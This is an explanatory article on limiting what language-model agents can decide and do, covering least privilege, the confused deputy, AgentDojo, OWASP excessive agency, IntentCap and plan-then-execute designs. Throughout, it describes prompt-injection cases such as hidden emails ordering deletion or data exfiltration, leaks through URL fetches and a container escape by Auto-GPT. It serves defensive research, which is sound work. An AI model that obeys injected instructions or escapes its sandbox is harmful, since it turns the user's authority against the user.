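# Least capability design: deciding which subtasks a language model should not be given

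## Background: agents, injected instructions and limited authority

Least capability design is a way of building software around a language model so that the model does only the steps that need it. Ordinary code, fixed plans and enforced rules do the rest. A language model is a program that predicts what text should follow the text it receives. By doing this it can summarise a letter, draft a reply or sort complaints by subject, which are very hard to program in ordinary code. But a model is less predictable than ordinary code, and people who can give it text can sometimes steer it. A designer therefore has to decide, for each part of a job, whether a model should do it and what actions the model's output should be able to trigger.

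Which subtasks to withhold from a model became a practical question once developers began connecting models to mailboxes, bank accounts and company files. Most of the research comes from computer security and concerns text that an attacker has planted for the model to read. Limiting what a model can do also limits the damage from its ordinary mistakes.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses actions in a loop to complete a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something, such as read a file. After a tool call, the software performs the action,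 appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of an email assistant whose user wants a to-do list updated with the action items from Julia's latest email. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox for Julia. The software runs the search and adds the text of her email to the prompt. On the next pass, the model picks out two action items and requests two additions to the list. The software makes them, and on the last pass the model reports that the list is up to date.

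The model never accesses the mailbox directly. It outputs text that names an action, and ordinary software performs or blocks that action, so a designer can put limits in the software. Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, as Bolin explains, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A sentence from an email that the agent opened early on is therefore still in the prompt much later, unless the software has condensed the conversation.

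### Prompt injection

Julia's email is untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or developer may have written or altered. Anyone who knows the user's address can add text to the mailbox, and so to the prompt. A prompt injection attack exploits this by getting the model to follow instructions in content it should only read. Willison imagines a stranger's email that tells an assistant named Marvin to delete all of the user's emails. When the user asks for a summary of the latest messages, the stranger's text enters the prompt, and the model responds with a request to delete the emails.

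Real attacks have become subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. It looks like a routine note about restructuring paperwork, but it includes a passing statement that the recipient's assistant has full authorization and a request for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process. OpenAI compares such messages to confidence tricks on call-centre staff, and notes that filters for malicious text usually miss them because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie.

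In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, the older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and poorly written software passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it uses everything in its prompt to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text asking for approval, the model receives the request and the hidden text as one stream.

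Developers mark each piece of text in the stream with a role, such as system, developer, user or tool, and train models to give some roles priority over others. These markers are a weaker barrier than they look. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical passages inside different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and marker disagreed. The classifiers mostly identified text in the style of a user as user text, even inside a tool marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The measurement requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can make it only on models with published weights,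 but the results fit David C's explanation from first principles.

Current models resist far more injections than those of 2023, but people disagree about whether better training could eventually close the gap. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. OpenAI has taken a similar view of its own browser agent, and Fortune (2025) quotes the company as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

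### Lowering the odds and giving a guarantee

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available defences by where they act. Some act on the model, which developers train or instruct to ignore commands in untrusted content. Others rely on the user, whom the software asks to confirm consequential actions such as paying, deleting, sending or publishing. The rest act on the system around the model, where ordinary code screens the model's input or restricts its output.

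Training stops many attacks in practice. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Asking users to confirm actions is less safe than it looks, because people who must approve everything soon stop checking what they approve. Willison expected users to click "OK" as fast as they could, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count approver fatigue as a risk in itself.

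A second distinction matters more for least capability design. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates probabilistic defences from deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes it unlikely that an attack will produce a tool call outside the set the designers accept. A deterministic defence makes it impossible, whatever the text in the prompt, because ordinary code checks every call and blocks those outside the set. Repeated attempts therefore don't help an attacker against a deterministic defence, but they do against a probabilistic one. If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 emails give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Real attackers do better, because they revise the text after each failure.

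A defense that acts on the system around the model does not necessarily provide a guarantee. A detector that scans incoming text for injections, for example, runs outside the agent's model, but it is usually another trained model, and an attacker can try to fool both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore class detectors as heuristic and consider isolation more promising, because it limits what an agent can do once it handles untrusted input.

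Guarantees also come with conditions. The one that Kolluri and colleagues describe holds if the system labels its data correctly and the designers have written the right policies, which are rules in ordinary code that allow or refuse tool calls. It further assumes that the user, the model that plans the steps and the code of the tools are trustworthy. A guarantee is limited to its stated terms. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service agent, human or AI, whom customers will sometimes deceive. The agent's employer therefore uses software to cap the refunds a customer can get. The cap limits the loss from any lie, but it does not prevent a wrongful refund below the cap.

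Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They accept that an agent that follows this rule cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can offer any reliable guarantees.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

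The idea of containing a component that might misbehave is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for computers that several people share. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for the flights in that agent's charge. The airline withholds the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management. Even if nobody suspects the reservation agents, the restriction is useful because it limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer people and programs to investigate if a list leaks.

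Under this principle, an email assistant asked for a summary should have permission to read but not to send or delete. The stranger who writes to Marvin then cannot get any email deleted, because the software has no delete tool to run. Two of the other principles from 1975 also apply directly: a system should refuse by default and allow only what someone has expressly permitted, and it should check every access, even when a request looks routine. Some recent work extends least privilege from what an agent may access to how much it may decide on its own.

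Least privilege still leaves the assistant with the permissions its task requires, and an injected sentence can try to misuse them. If the user asks the assistant to reply to Julia, for example, it needs permission to send. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this problem through what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated programs into machine code, kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the operating system gave it a licence to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

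No single part of the code was clearly wrong. The compiler needed its licence, and users had good reasons to choose where their output went. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

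An agent that reads mail is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with the user's authority over the mailbox while taking in text from strangers, and an injection succeeds when a stranger's text controls how the agent uses that authority. Willison made the connection in 2023. David C adds that the agent's case is worse, because engineers could repair the compiler to keep its two sources of authority apart, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". If no repair inside the model is dependable, the remaining option is to reduce the model's authority. David C repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A random correspondent has no right to delete the user's mail, so a model should not be able to delete it while reading that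 correspondent's message.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the evidence on whether such designs work comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings, or suites, filled with invented emails, transactions, messages and bookings. An agent gets tools that read and change this data, 74 of them across the four suites. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a particular file. An injected task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email, and pairs every user task with every injected task in the same suite.

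| Suite | What the agent handles | User tasks | Injected tasks (2024) | Pairs (2024) | Pairs (version 1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car rental | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments, bills, statements | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
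| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The last column comes from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection. All of the growth is in Workspace. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark, is listed in the US government's data catalogue. It added Workspace attacks that aim to steal data in bulk, and the original project later adopted them. Workspace now accounts for 59% of the pairs, up from 38%, so overall attack success rates on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

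After each run, ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts to check whether, for example, the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes correctly with no attack present. Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Definitions of utility under attack vary. Debenedetti and colleagues count a pair only if the agent completes the user's task with no side effects from the attack. *SecOPD* counts any completion of the user's task, so a run that pays the bill and also pays the attacker raises both utility under attack and attack success rate.

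Several features of the benchmark affect how its figures should be interpreted. Its tasks are short. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark, puts the average at three tool calls, though some tasks need as many as 18. Some injections overwrite information that the user's task depends on, which makes the measured utility under attack somewhat too low. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the attacker's text replaces the contents of a bill, so even a perfectly secure agent cannot pay it. In 17% of the original pairs, the tools that the user's task requires are also sufficient for the attack, so withholding unneeded tools cannot help.

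The largest caveat is that many papers, *SecOPD* among them, report results against just one of the few fixed injection texts that come with AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues meant the benchmark to be extended with attacks that adapt to each defence, and warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack and little else. A low attack success rate for a probabilistic defence may therefore show only that the defence stops that one text. The performance of a deterministic defence depends less on the choice of text, and a successful attack against one points to a faulty rule, a wrong label, or a harm that the guarantee never covered.

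## Permissions, autonomy and discretion: what is being limited

A proposal to limit an agent may concern its ability, permissions, autonomy or discretion, and a design can be strict about one of these and loose about another. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), helps to separate them with the example of a user who wants to book a meeting with a colleague. In the most restricted version, the agent reads both calendars and suggests times, and the user makes the booking. In the next, the agent sends the invitation once the user agrees to a time. In the third, it picks the best slot and books it without checking with the user. In the last, nobody requests a meeting. The agent reads in the summary of a web conference that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and it books the meeting.

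Ability is how well the model performs a task, such as working out from the summary who agreed to what. The same model could run all four versions. Permissions are what the agent's accounts and credentials allow. The first version only needs to read calendars, while the others must also write to them. Autonomy is acting without being asked. The second and third versions can have identical permissions, but the third has more autonomy because no person approves the booking. AWS makes a similar distinction, using "agency" for the scope of permitted actions, and notes that an agent can have a lot of agency and little autonomy, or the reverse.

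Discretion is the set of actions that the model's output can cause at a given step, together with their arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. Suppose ordinary code finds three slots when everyone is free, the model returns the number of one slot, and the code invites the people the user named. The model's output can then cause three different bookings. If the model instead writes the whole invitation, including the guest list, a sentence injected into its input can add a stranger to the meeting. The agent has the same permissions and autonomy in both designs.

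Let f(o) be what the surrounding software does when the model outputs the text o. Discretion at that step is the set { f(o) : o is any possible output }. The definition includes outputs that a well-trained model would almost never produce, so only a change to the software, not better training, can shrink the set. Another AWS post similarly recommends putting deterministic controls outside the agent.

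Requiring a person's approval for an action reduces the model's autonomy, but the action still belongs to the set, because the model selects it and a tired approver may agree without looking. The set also includes anything that other software does because of the model's output, if nothing checks that output first.

### Counting discretion

Suppose a model sorts incoming mail, and the software accepts only five answers: archive, flag, mark as spam, move to the receipts folder, or forward to the accounts department. If the model can instead write the forwarding address as free text, it has about 209 billion (26⁸) addresses to choose from, even if the software accepts only addresses of eight lowercase letters at one mail provider. If the software accepts only the user's 30 contacts, the model has 34 possible answers, made up of the four other actions and 30 ways to forward.

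A shell is a program that runs typed commands on a computer. With 95 printable characters, there are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible commands of 20 characters. Most of them do nothing, but one short command can download and run a program of any length, so a shell lets its user do anything the computer allows their account to do.

| What the software accepts from the model | Size of the set at one step |
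|---|---|
| One of five fixed actions | 5 |
| The same, forwarding to any of 30 contacts | 34 |
| The same, forwarding to any eight-letter address at one provider | About 209 billion |
| Any shell command | Whatever the account can do |

The number of options open to a model indicates whether a person can check them all. A reviewer can go through 34 outcomes and ask what would happen if an attacker chose each one. Nobody can do that for 209 billion addresses, so the reviewer has to rely on a rule that covers them all. The number is a poor measure of harm, because five actions that include deleting the mailbox are more dangerous than billions of possible searches within it. Choices also multiply over a task. Ten rounds of the five-way choice allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences, and a sequence can do harm that none of its steps does alone.

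Removing an argument is often easier than removing an action. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by NCC Group, a security company that tests such systems, recommends hiding arguments from the model whenever possible. For example, if an agent can change account settings, ordinary code should look up the user ID so that the model never supplies it. NCC Group also advises against giving a model any problem that ordinary code can solve.

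### Excessive agency and least agency

The best-known industry guidance comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of software risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whether the model went wrong because of an attack, an ordinary mistake or something else. The document names three root causes and illustrates them with an assistant that summarises a user's mail. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it.

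The first cause is excessive functionality. The developer chose a mail tool that can send messages as well as read them, and a tool that only reads would have prevented the leak. The second is excessive permissions in the credentials, which the developer can fix by logging in to the mail service with read-only access. The third is excessive autonomy, which the developer can reduce by making the user review each message and press send. OWASP treats logging and rate limits separately because they reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

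Limiting functionality applies least privilege to the tool, and limiting permissions applies it to the account behind the tool. Limiting autonomy goes further, because an agent with only the access its job requires may still use it without anyone checking. OWASP comes close to addressing discretion when it warns about open-ended tools. If an application needs to write a file, OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files over a shell command, because the shell would also accept any other command.

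In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list of risks for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but needed to cover agent security in more depth. The new list introduced a principle called least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises as granting agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The developer Velida, in *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, quotes the list's more concrete rule that each tool should have a profile that fixes its permissions, its maximum rate of use and the network destinations it may contact.

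Much of least agency is least privilege in finer detail, but it adds that a developer should have to justify an agent's autonomy as well as its access. It still doesn't specify how much the model may decide within a permitted action. In slides titled *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and emails the data out in its summary. Every call is within policy, but the deletion is possible because the designer let the model decide what "old" means, when ordinary code could have decided it by comparing dates.

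*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) addresses this gap by applying least privilege at several levels. Besides asking which tools an agent can see, a designer should ask whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments are acceptable, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what authority a helper agent receives.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the same three causes for the new edition, which was the first to use incident data. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents and had enough detail to classify 6,639 of them, but a vote of practitioners still made up three quarters of each score. In the announcement from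 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the list, describes excessive agency as the risk on which the vote and the incident data agree most clearly.

In the ReversingLabs account, Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disagrees with the advice and thinks it could make systems less secure. Maccherone argues that a system can repair its own flaws only if the AI has enough agency to do so, and that cutting agency leaves those flaws open. This is a reasonable worry about an agent whose job is to fix software, but a weak reason to let a mail summariser send email.

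### Permissions that follow the task and the source

Most agents fall far short of least privilege. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task needs it. A developer who sets permissions once has to cover everything a user might ask for. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that such a broad set will often exceed what any one task requires, and that an injected instruction can use the extra permissions. For example, if a user asks for a summary in the morning and a payment in the afternoon, the agent shouldn't be able to make payments in the morning.

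*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to an agent's lasting identity, and to adjust them as the task changes. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends a minimal standing role plus temporary access. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes comparing the plans that could do the job and choosing one that needs little authority before trimming permissions.

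A second argument is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. David C repeats this rule of thumb, and NCC Group agrees with it. When a prompt has several sources, the least trusted one sets the limit, so a model's permissions cannot stay fixed for a whole session as a human user's can. A model that reads another model's output, such as a summary of a malicious review, deserves no more trust than the model that wrote it.

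This rule is blunt when applied to the whole prompt, because many tasks mix trusted and untrusted text. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue (a report of a problem or task) in a named repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The PDFs should determine what goes in the spreadsheets and perhaps the text of the issue, but they should not influence which repository receives it. A list of permitted tools cannot enforce that distinction, because opening an issue is permitted and an attacker's repository looks like any other. Even without an attacker, the model may mistake a table heading for the repository's name if a script runs the extracted text together.

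It is hard to decide who should write permissions this specific. In conventional software a developer writes them in advance, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that an agent often has only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. A model that derives the permissions from that request can get them wrong, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may lead to requests for more permissions than the user intended.

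Researchers have responded by restricting the model's role in setting permissions. In the experiments of *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), people reviewed each task's permissions beforehand and the model could not write or extend them. That is safe but hard to do for every new request. *Trident* (2026) has a model choose permission templates from a prepared library. If the user says "at most $2,500", the model can lower a template's spending cap to that amount, but it cannot write a template or widen one.

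### IntentCap

Zheng and colleagues' own system, IntentCap, lets a model propose permissions freely and has deterministic code accept or reject them. The permissions are leases, which are short-lived versions of the capability that Hardy proposed. Each lease specifies an operation, the object it applies to and the arguments, as well as how often the agent may use the lease, when it expires and how far the agent may delegate it.

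Each field in a lease can come from only one of four sources. The user's request supplies the goal, the selected objects, the permitted destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions, such as a company's procedure for handling reports, supply the permitted steps. A tool's description supplies the form of the call and the scope of its credentials. Everything the agent observes while working, including document contents, supplies only data.

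IntentCap labels text by its position, so a user's message is labeled as the user's and a tool's result as an observation, regardless of content. Ordinary code then reads the user's maximum authority from structured fields, such as the files the user selected and the repository the user named. The model drafts a lease within that maximum. Before the action runs, a checker verifies that each field came from the right source and that the lease stays within the user's maximum authority.

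In the PDF task, the draft lease permits the model to create one new issue in the user's repository. The lease cites where the repository's name appears in the user's request, and the checker confirms the match. If hidden text in a PDF gets the model to name the attacker's repository instead, that name does not appear in the user's request, so the checker refuses the lease. An approved lease expires after one use. The model's remaining discretion is mostly over the text of the issue, which a malicious PDF can still influence.

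Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from AgentDojo and three other benchmarks, and it accepted no unsafe action. In a test of usefulness, IntentCap covered all 3,813 legitimate reference actions and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks against known correct answers. When the researchers merged all four sources into one trusted source, the system accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). When they merged only two, it accepted between 43% and 50%, depending on the pair.

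These are good results for the checker, but weaker evidence about an agent in use. The replayed actions were recorded or constructed beforehand, so no attacker could respond to a refusal. Zheng and colleagues leave to future work attacks on the labelling and on the drafting of leases, end-to-end attack success, and the delay the checks add. The 94% is also unsurprising if many of the test events are violations precisely because a value came from the wrong source, though it does show that the checker depends on correct labels.

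The usefulness figures have a similar limit, because a reference action is already the right one for the task, whereas real users paste in emails and refer to things vaguely. When the origin of some text is unclear, as with a document pasted into the user's message, the prototype does not let that text fill any field that carries authority. This default is safe but will sometimes block what the user wanted.

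### Three hard cases

An agent with read-only access can still leak private data if one of its tools can fetch any web address. Fetching an address sends its text to a server, and the model chooses that text. If the model follows an injected instruction to add the contents of a private email to the end of an address on the attacker's site, the server's log will record them. A 1,000-character address has room for about 150 words. A review of permissions may class the tool as read-only because it changes nothing in the user's accounts, but it gives the model discretion to send any text to anyone with a web server. *Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends checking the effects of a call rather than its interface for this kind of reason.

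Velida's health-data assistant has a safer design. Its 12 tools are also read-only, but the software fixes the server they contact, and the model can affect only the rest of the request. The software rejects any query for more than 365 days of data. Someone who hijacked the model could run unnecessary queries but could not use these tools to send the results to their own server.

Limiting a model to yes or no narrows its discretion, but one of the two answers may still trigger a payment. Suppose the model reads invoices, and the accounting software pays each one it approves. The model has no access to the bank account, so a review of its permissions would miss this power. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses the term gatekeeping for cases where an agent lacks access itself but can approve someone else's. If the software takes the payee and the amount from the invoice, whoever writes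 the invoice chooses both and needs only a yes from the model. To contain this, ordinary code can require each invoice to match an existing order placed with a known supplier. A wrong yes can then release only a payment that matches an order the company placed. In many companies, that check could replace the model's decision altogether, leaving the model to read the figures off a scanned page.

When a model writes code that then runs, the list of tools is almost no guide to its discretion, because the only tool may be one that runs whatever program the model writes. The limits come from the environment in which the code runs: the files it can open, the networks it can reach and the passwords stored there. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Auto-GPT, an early agent, in which a web page contained instructions to download and run a script. The agent ran the script inside a container, which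 is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the computer, but the container was misconfigured and the script escaped and ran on the host machine. The model's discretion therefore included everything the faulty container allowed, regardless of what the designers had intended.

Code that a model writes can also run later, on a system with more permissions than the model has. If a company's servers automatically install a model's changes to the company's software, the model's discretion includes whatever those servers can do, even if the model has no passwords. A designer can require a person or a test to check each change first, or can have the model write in a restricted language whose only operations are approved tool calls, so that ordinary code can inspect each call before it runs.

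## Fixing the steps before the model reads untrusted content

An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one, so an instruction hidden in a result can change what the agent does next. A designer can prevent this by fixing the actions before any model reads untrusted content, so that a hidden instruction cannot add new ones. The seven main designs of this kind are a workflow that a developer writes by hand and six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe.

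The six share the principle that untrusted input must not trigger consequential actions. At a minimum, an agent that has read such input must have no tool that could damage the system or expose private data. Its output also should not cause harm later, for example by hiding private data in a link or misleading another agent. In a post about the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into a prompt controls everything the model then outputs, including its tool calls.

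These designs mainly protect a task's control flow, meaning which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. They do less to protect its data flow, meaning the values passed to those actions as arguments. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep running across many requests, notes that an attack on data flow needs no explicit instruction. An agent can make a transfer the user asked for but send the money to an account number that an attacker wrote into a document. A system has control-flow integrity if untrusted content cannot add actions to the plan. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, take the term from conventional software security, where it means that an attacker cannot divert a running program from the paths its author wrote.

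The table lists the designs from most to least restrictive.

| Design | Who decides the steps | What the model may output | Jobs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-written workflow | A developer, in advance for every user | A value that fills a gap in the workflow | Common jobs with the same stages every time |
| Action selector | A developer writes the actions, and a model picks from them | The name of an action, sometimes with a few details | Routine requests, such as customer service |
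| Map-reduce | A developer, or a model that reads only the request | One short answer per document, such as yes or no | Sorting or filtering many documents |
| Context minimisation | A developer | A query, then a reply written after the software has deleted the user's message | Lookups for users who may be hostile |
| Plan-then-execute | A model, for each request | A plan, then text for the gaps in it | Short tasks with a predictable sequence |
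| Dual-model pattern | A model that never reads untrusted content | Actions from one model, and only text from the other | Summarising and drafting |
| Code-then-execute | A model, which writes a program for each request | A program, then values for its variables | Tasks with loops and conditions |

### Workflows written by a developer

In a workflow, a developer writes the steps in ordinary code, which calls a model only at set points. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes leaving looping, branching and error handling to code, because they are correct only if they run exactly as specified, and giving the model tasks with no single correct output, such as understanding a sentence or summarising a page. In the paper's example, a job works through a list of web pages. A model running the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, but a three-line loop in code visits each page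 once.

Workflows are also cheaper to run. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), on automating IT operations, distinguishes three levels of automation. At the first, ordinary code does the whole job without a model. At the second, code runs the steps and a model only interprets or classifies at particular stages, which takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At the third, agents reason independently within set limits and use 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. The paper's system extracts fixed workflows from the records of agents' past runs, so a company can let an agent explore a new job, then move it into code once the steps stop changing. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), on assigning customs codes to goods, repeats a common argument among practitioners that a workflow gives more consistent results and is easier to debug if the stages of a task are stable and known in advance.

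In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) argue for workflows on grounds of reliability. Conventional software goes through weeks of design, testing and gradual release, whereas an agent improvises a procedure in seconds and runs it at once on the user's real accounts. In their example, a user wants to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. An ordinary agent with access to booking and payment tools searches the inbox, where any message may contain an injection. In their workflow, a model checks each incoming email for a recommended place to stay and extracts the place, the dates and the web address. Ordinary code then checks that the address belongs to a trusted booking site and adds a booking button to the email, and nothing more happens until the user clicks it.

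An injection can still make the button appear on the wrong email or carry the wrong dates, but it cannot forward the inbox or delete files, because the workflow has no step for either. Geambasu and colleagues don't claim this is the best design, and they are unsure how usable an inbox would be with many such buttons. They think an agent that has to respond within seconds is unlikely to come up with this design.

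The drawback is that somebody has to write the workflow first. Geambasu and colleagues propose a shared store where teams of AI agents build and test workflows for many users to reuse. If the store has no match for a request, the user can wait for a new workflow or let an ordinary agent improvise without any of a workflow's protection.

### Action selector, map-reduce and context minimisation

A workflow handles one kind of request, while an action selector handles several by letting a model choose among actions a developer has written. A shop's chatbot, for example, might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings for passwords or payment details. The model translates the customer's request into one of these actions and never sees the result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this to a switch statement, which picks one of several listed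 branches in a program.

Text in an order record or on a web page cannot influence the model's choice of action, since the model never reads it. Malicious text in the request itself, such as a scammer's message that a customer pastes in, can influence the choice, but it can only trigger one of the listed actions. Some versions let the model fill in a template, such as a database query with a gap for a product name, and each gap gives the model more discretion. Developers have to do most of the work in an action selector, and it cannot handle requests they did not foresee.

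Map-reduce, named after a method of splitting large computations across many machines, is a design for jobs that consist of reading. Models read the documents one at a time. Suppose a user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. An ordinary agent may read many files in the same prompt, so a sentence in one can affect what happens to the rest. In map-reduce, the software starts a separate model for each file, gives it no tools, and accepts only a yes or no on whether the file is an invoice. A final step sends the files marked yes. If the folder holds 200 files and an attacker wrote one of them, the attacker controls one answer out of 200. The attacker can get that file sent to the accounts department, but could have done the same by writing a convincing invoice.

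Ordinary code can do the final step. A second model can also do it if software first checks that every answer has a harmless form, such as a number, and the model never reads the files. If it opened the chosen invoices to write a covering note, a model that can send email would be reading any malicious file that had received a yes.

Context minimisation deals with hostile users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. Software then deletes the message from the prompt, and the model writes its reply from the database results alone. The demand for a discount can't influence the reply directly, though it may have influenced the query and so the choice of offers. Willison's post about their paper describes being slightly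 confused by this pattern, but takes it to work only if the results cannot contain any of the customer's text.

### Plan-then-execute

The designs so far need a developer who knows roughly what users will ask for. In plan-then-execute, a model writes the steps for each new request, and it does so before it reads any outside data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant with access to a calendar and a mailbox, whose user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two tool calls:

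1. Read today's calendar entries.
2. Send an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body still to be filled in.

Software makes the first call and passes the entries to a model, which writes the body. Software then makes the second call and stops.

Suppose an outsider sends the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to copy the schedule to an outside address. An ordinary agent could add that address as a recipient or send it a second email. Here neither can happen, because the software takes the recipient from the plan, and the plan contains no third call. But the injected text can still control the body of the email. The boss might receive a false schedule, a link to a fake login page or a request to approve a payment, all from the user's own address. The plan meets the first half of the shared principle, because the invitation did not trigger the email, but not the second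 half, which requires the agent's output to do no harm later.

The recipient is safe only because the plan contains the address. The user typed a name, so the planner has to get the address from a trusted source, such as a company directory. If the plan instead searched old emails for the address, an attacker's email could supply a different one. Some requests need a step like that, such as telling the user's regular collaborators about a vacation when nobody has listed those collaborators in advance.

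The protection also depends on what carries out the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues describe executors that range from a simple loop in code to a full agent that works out how to do each step. For such an agent, they recommend applying least privilege at each step. An agent adding up costs should have a calculator but no way to send email, even if the next step is to email the total. Whichever executor is used, a plan that lists tools without their arguments is a loose limit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if a plan allows an assistant to find and move files, an injection could make it find private files and move them to a public network drive.

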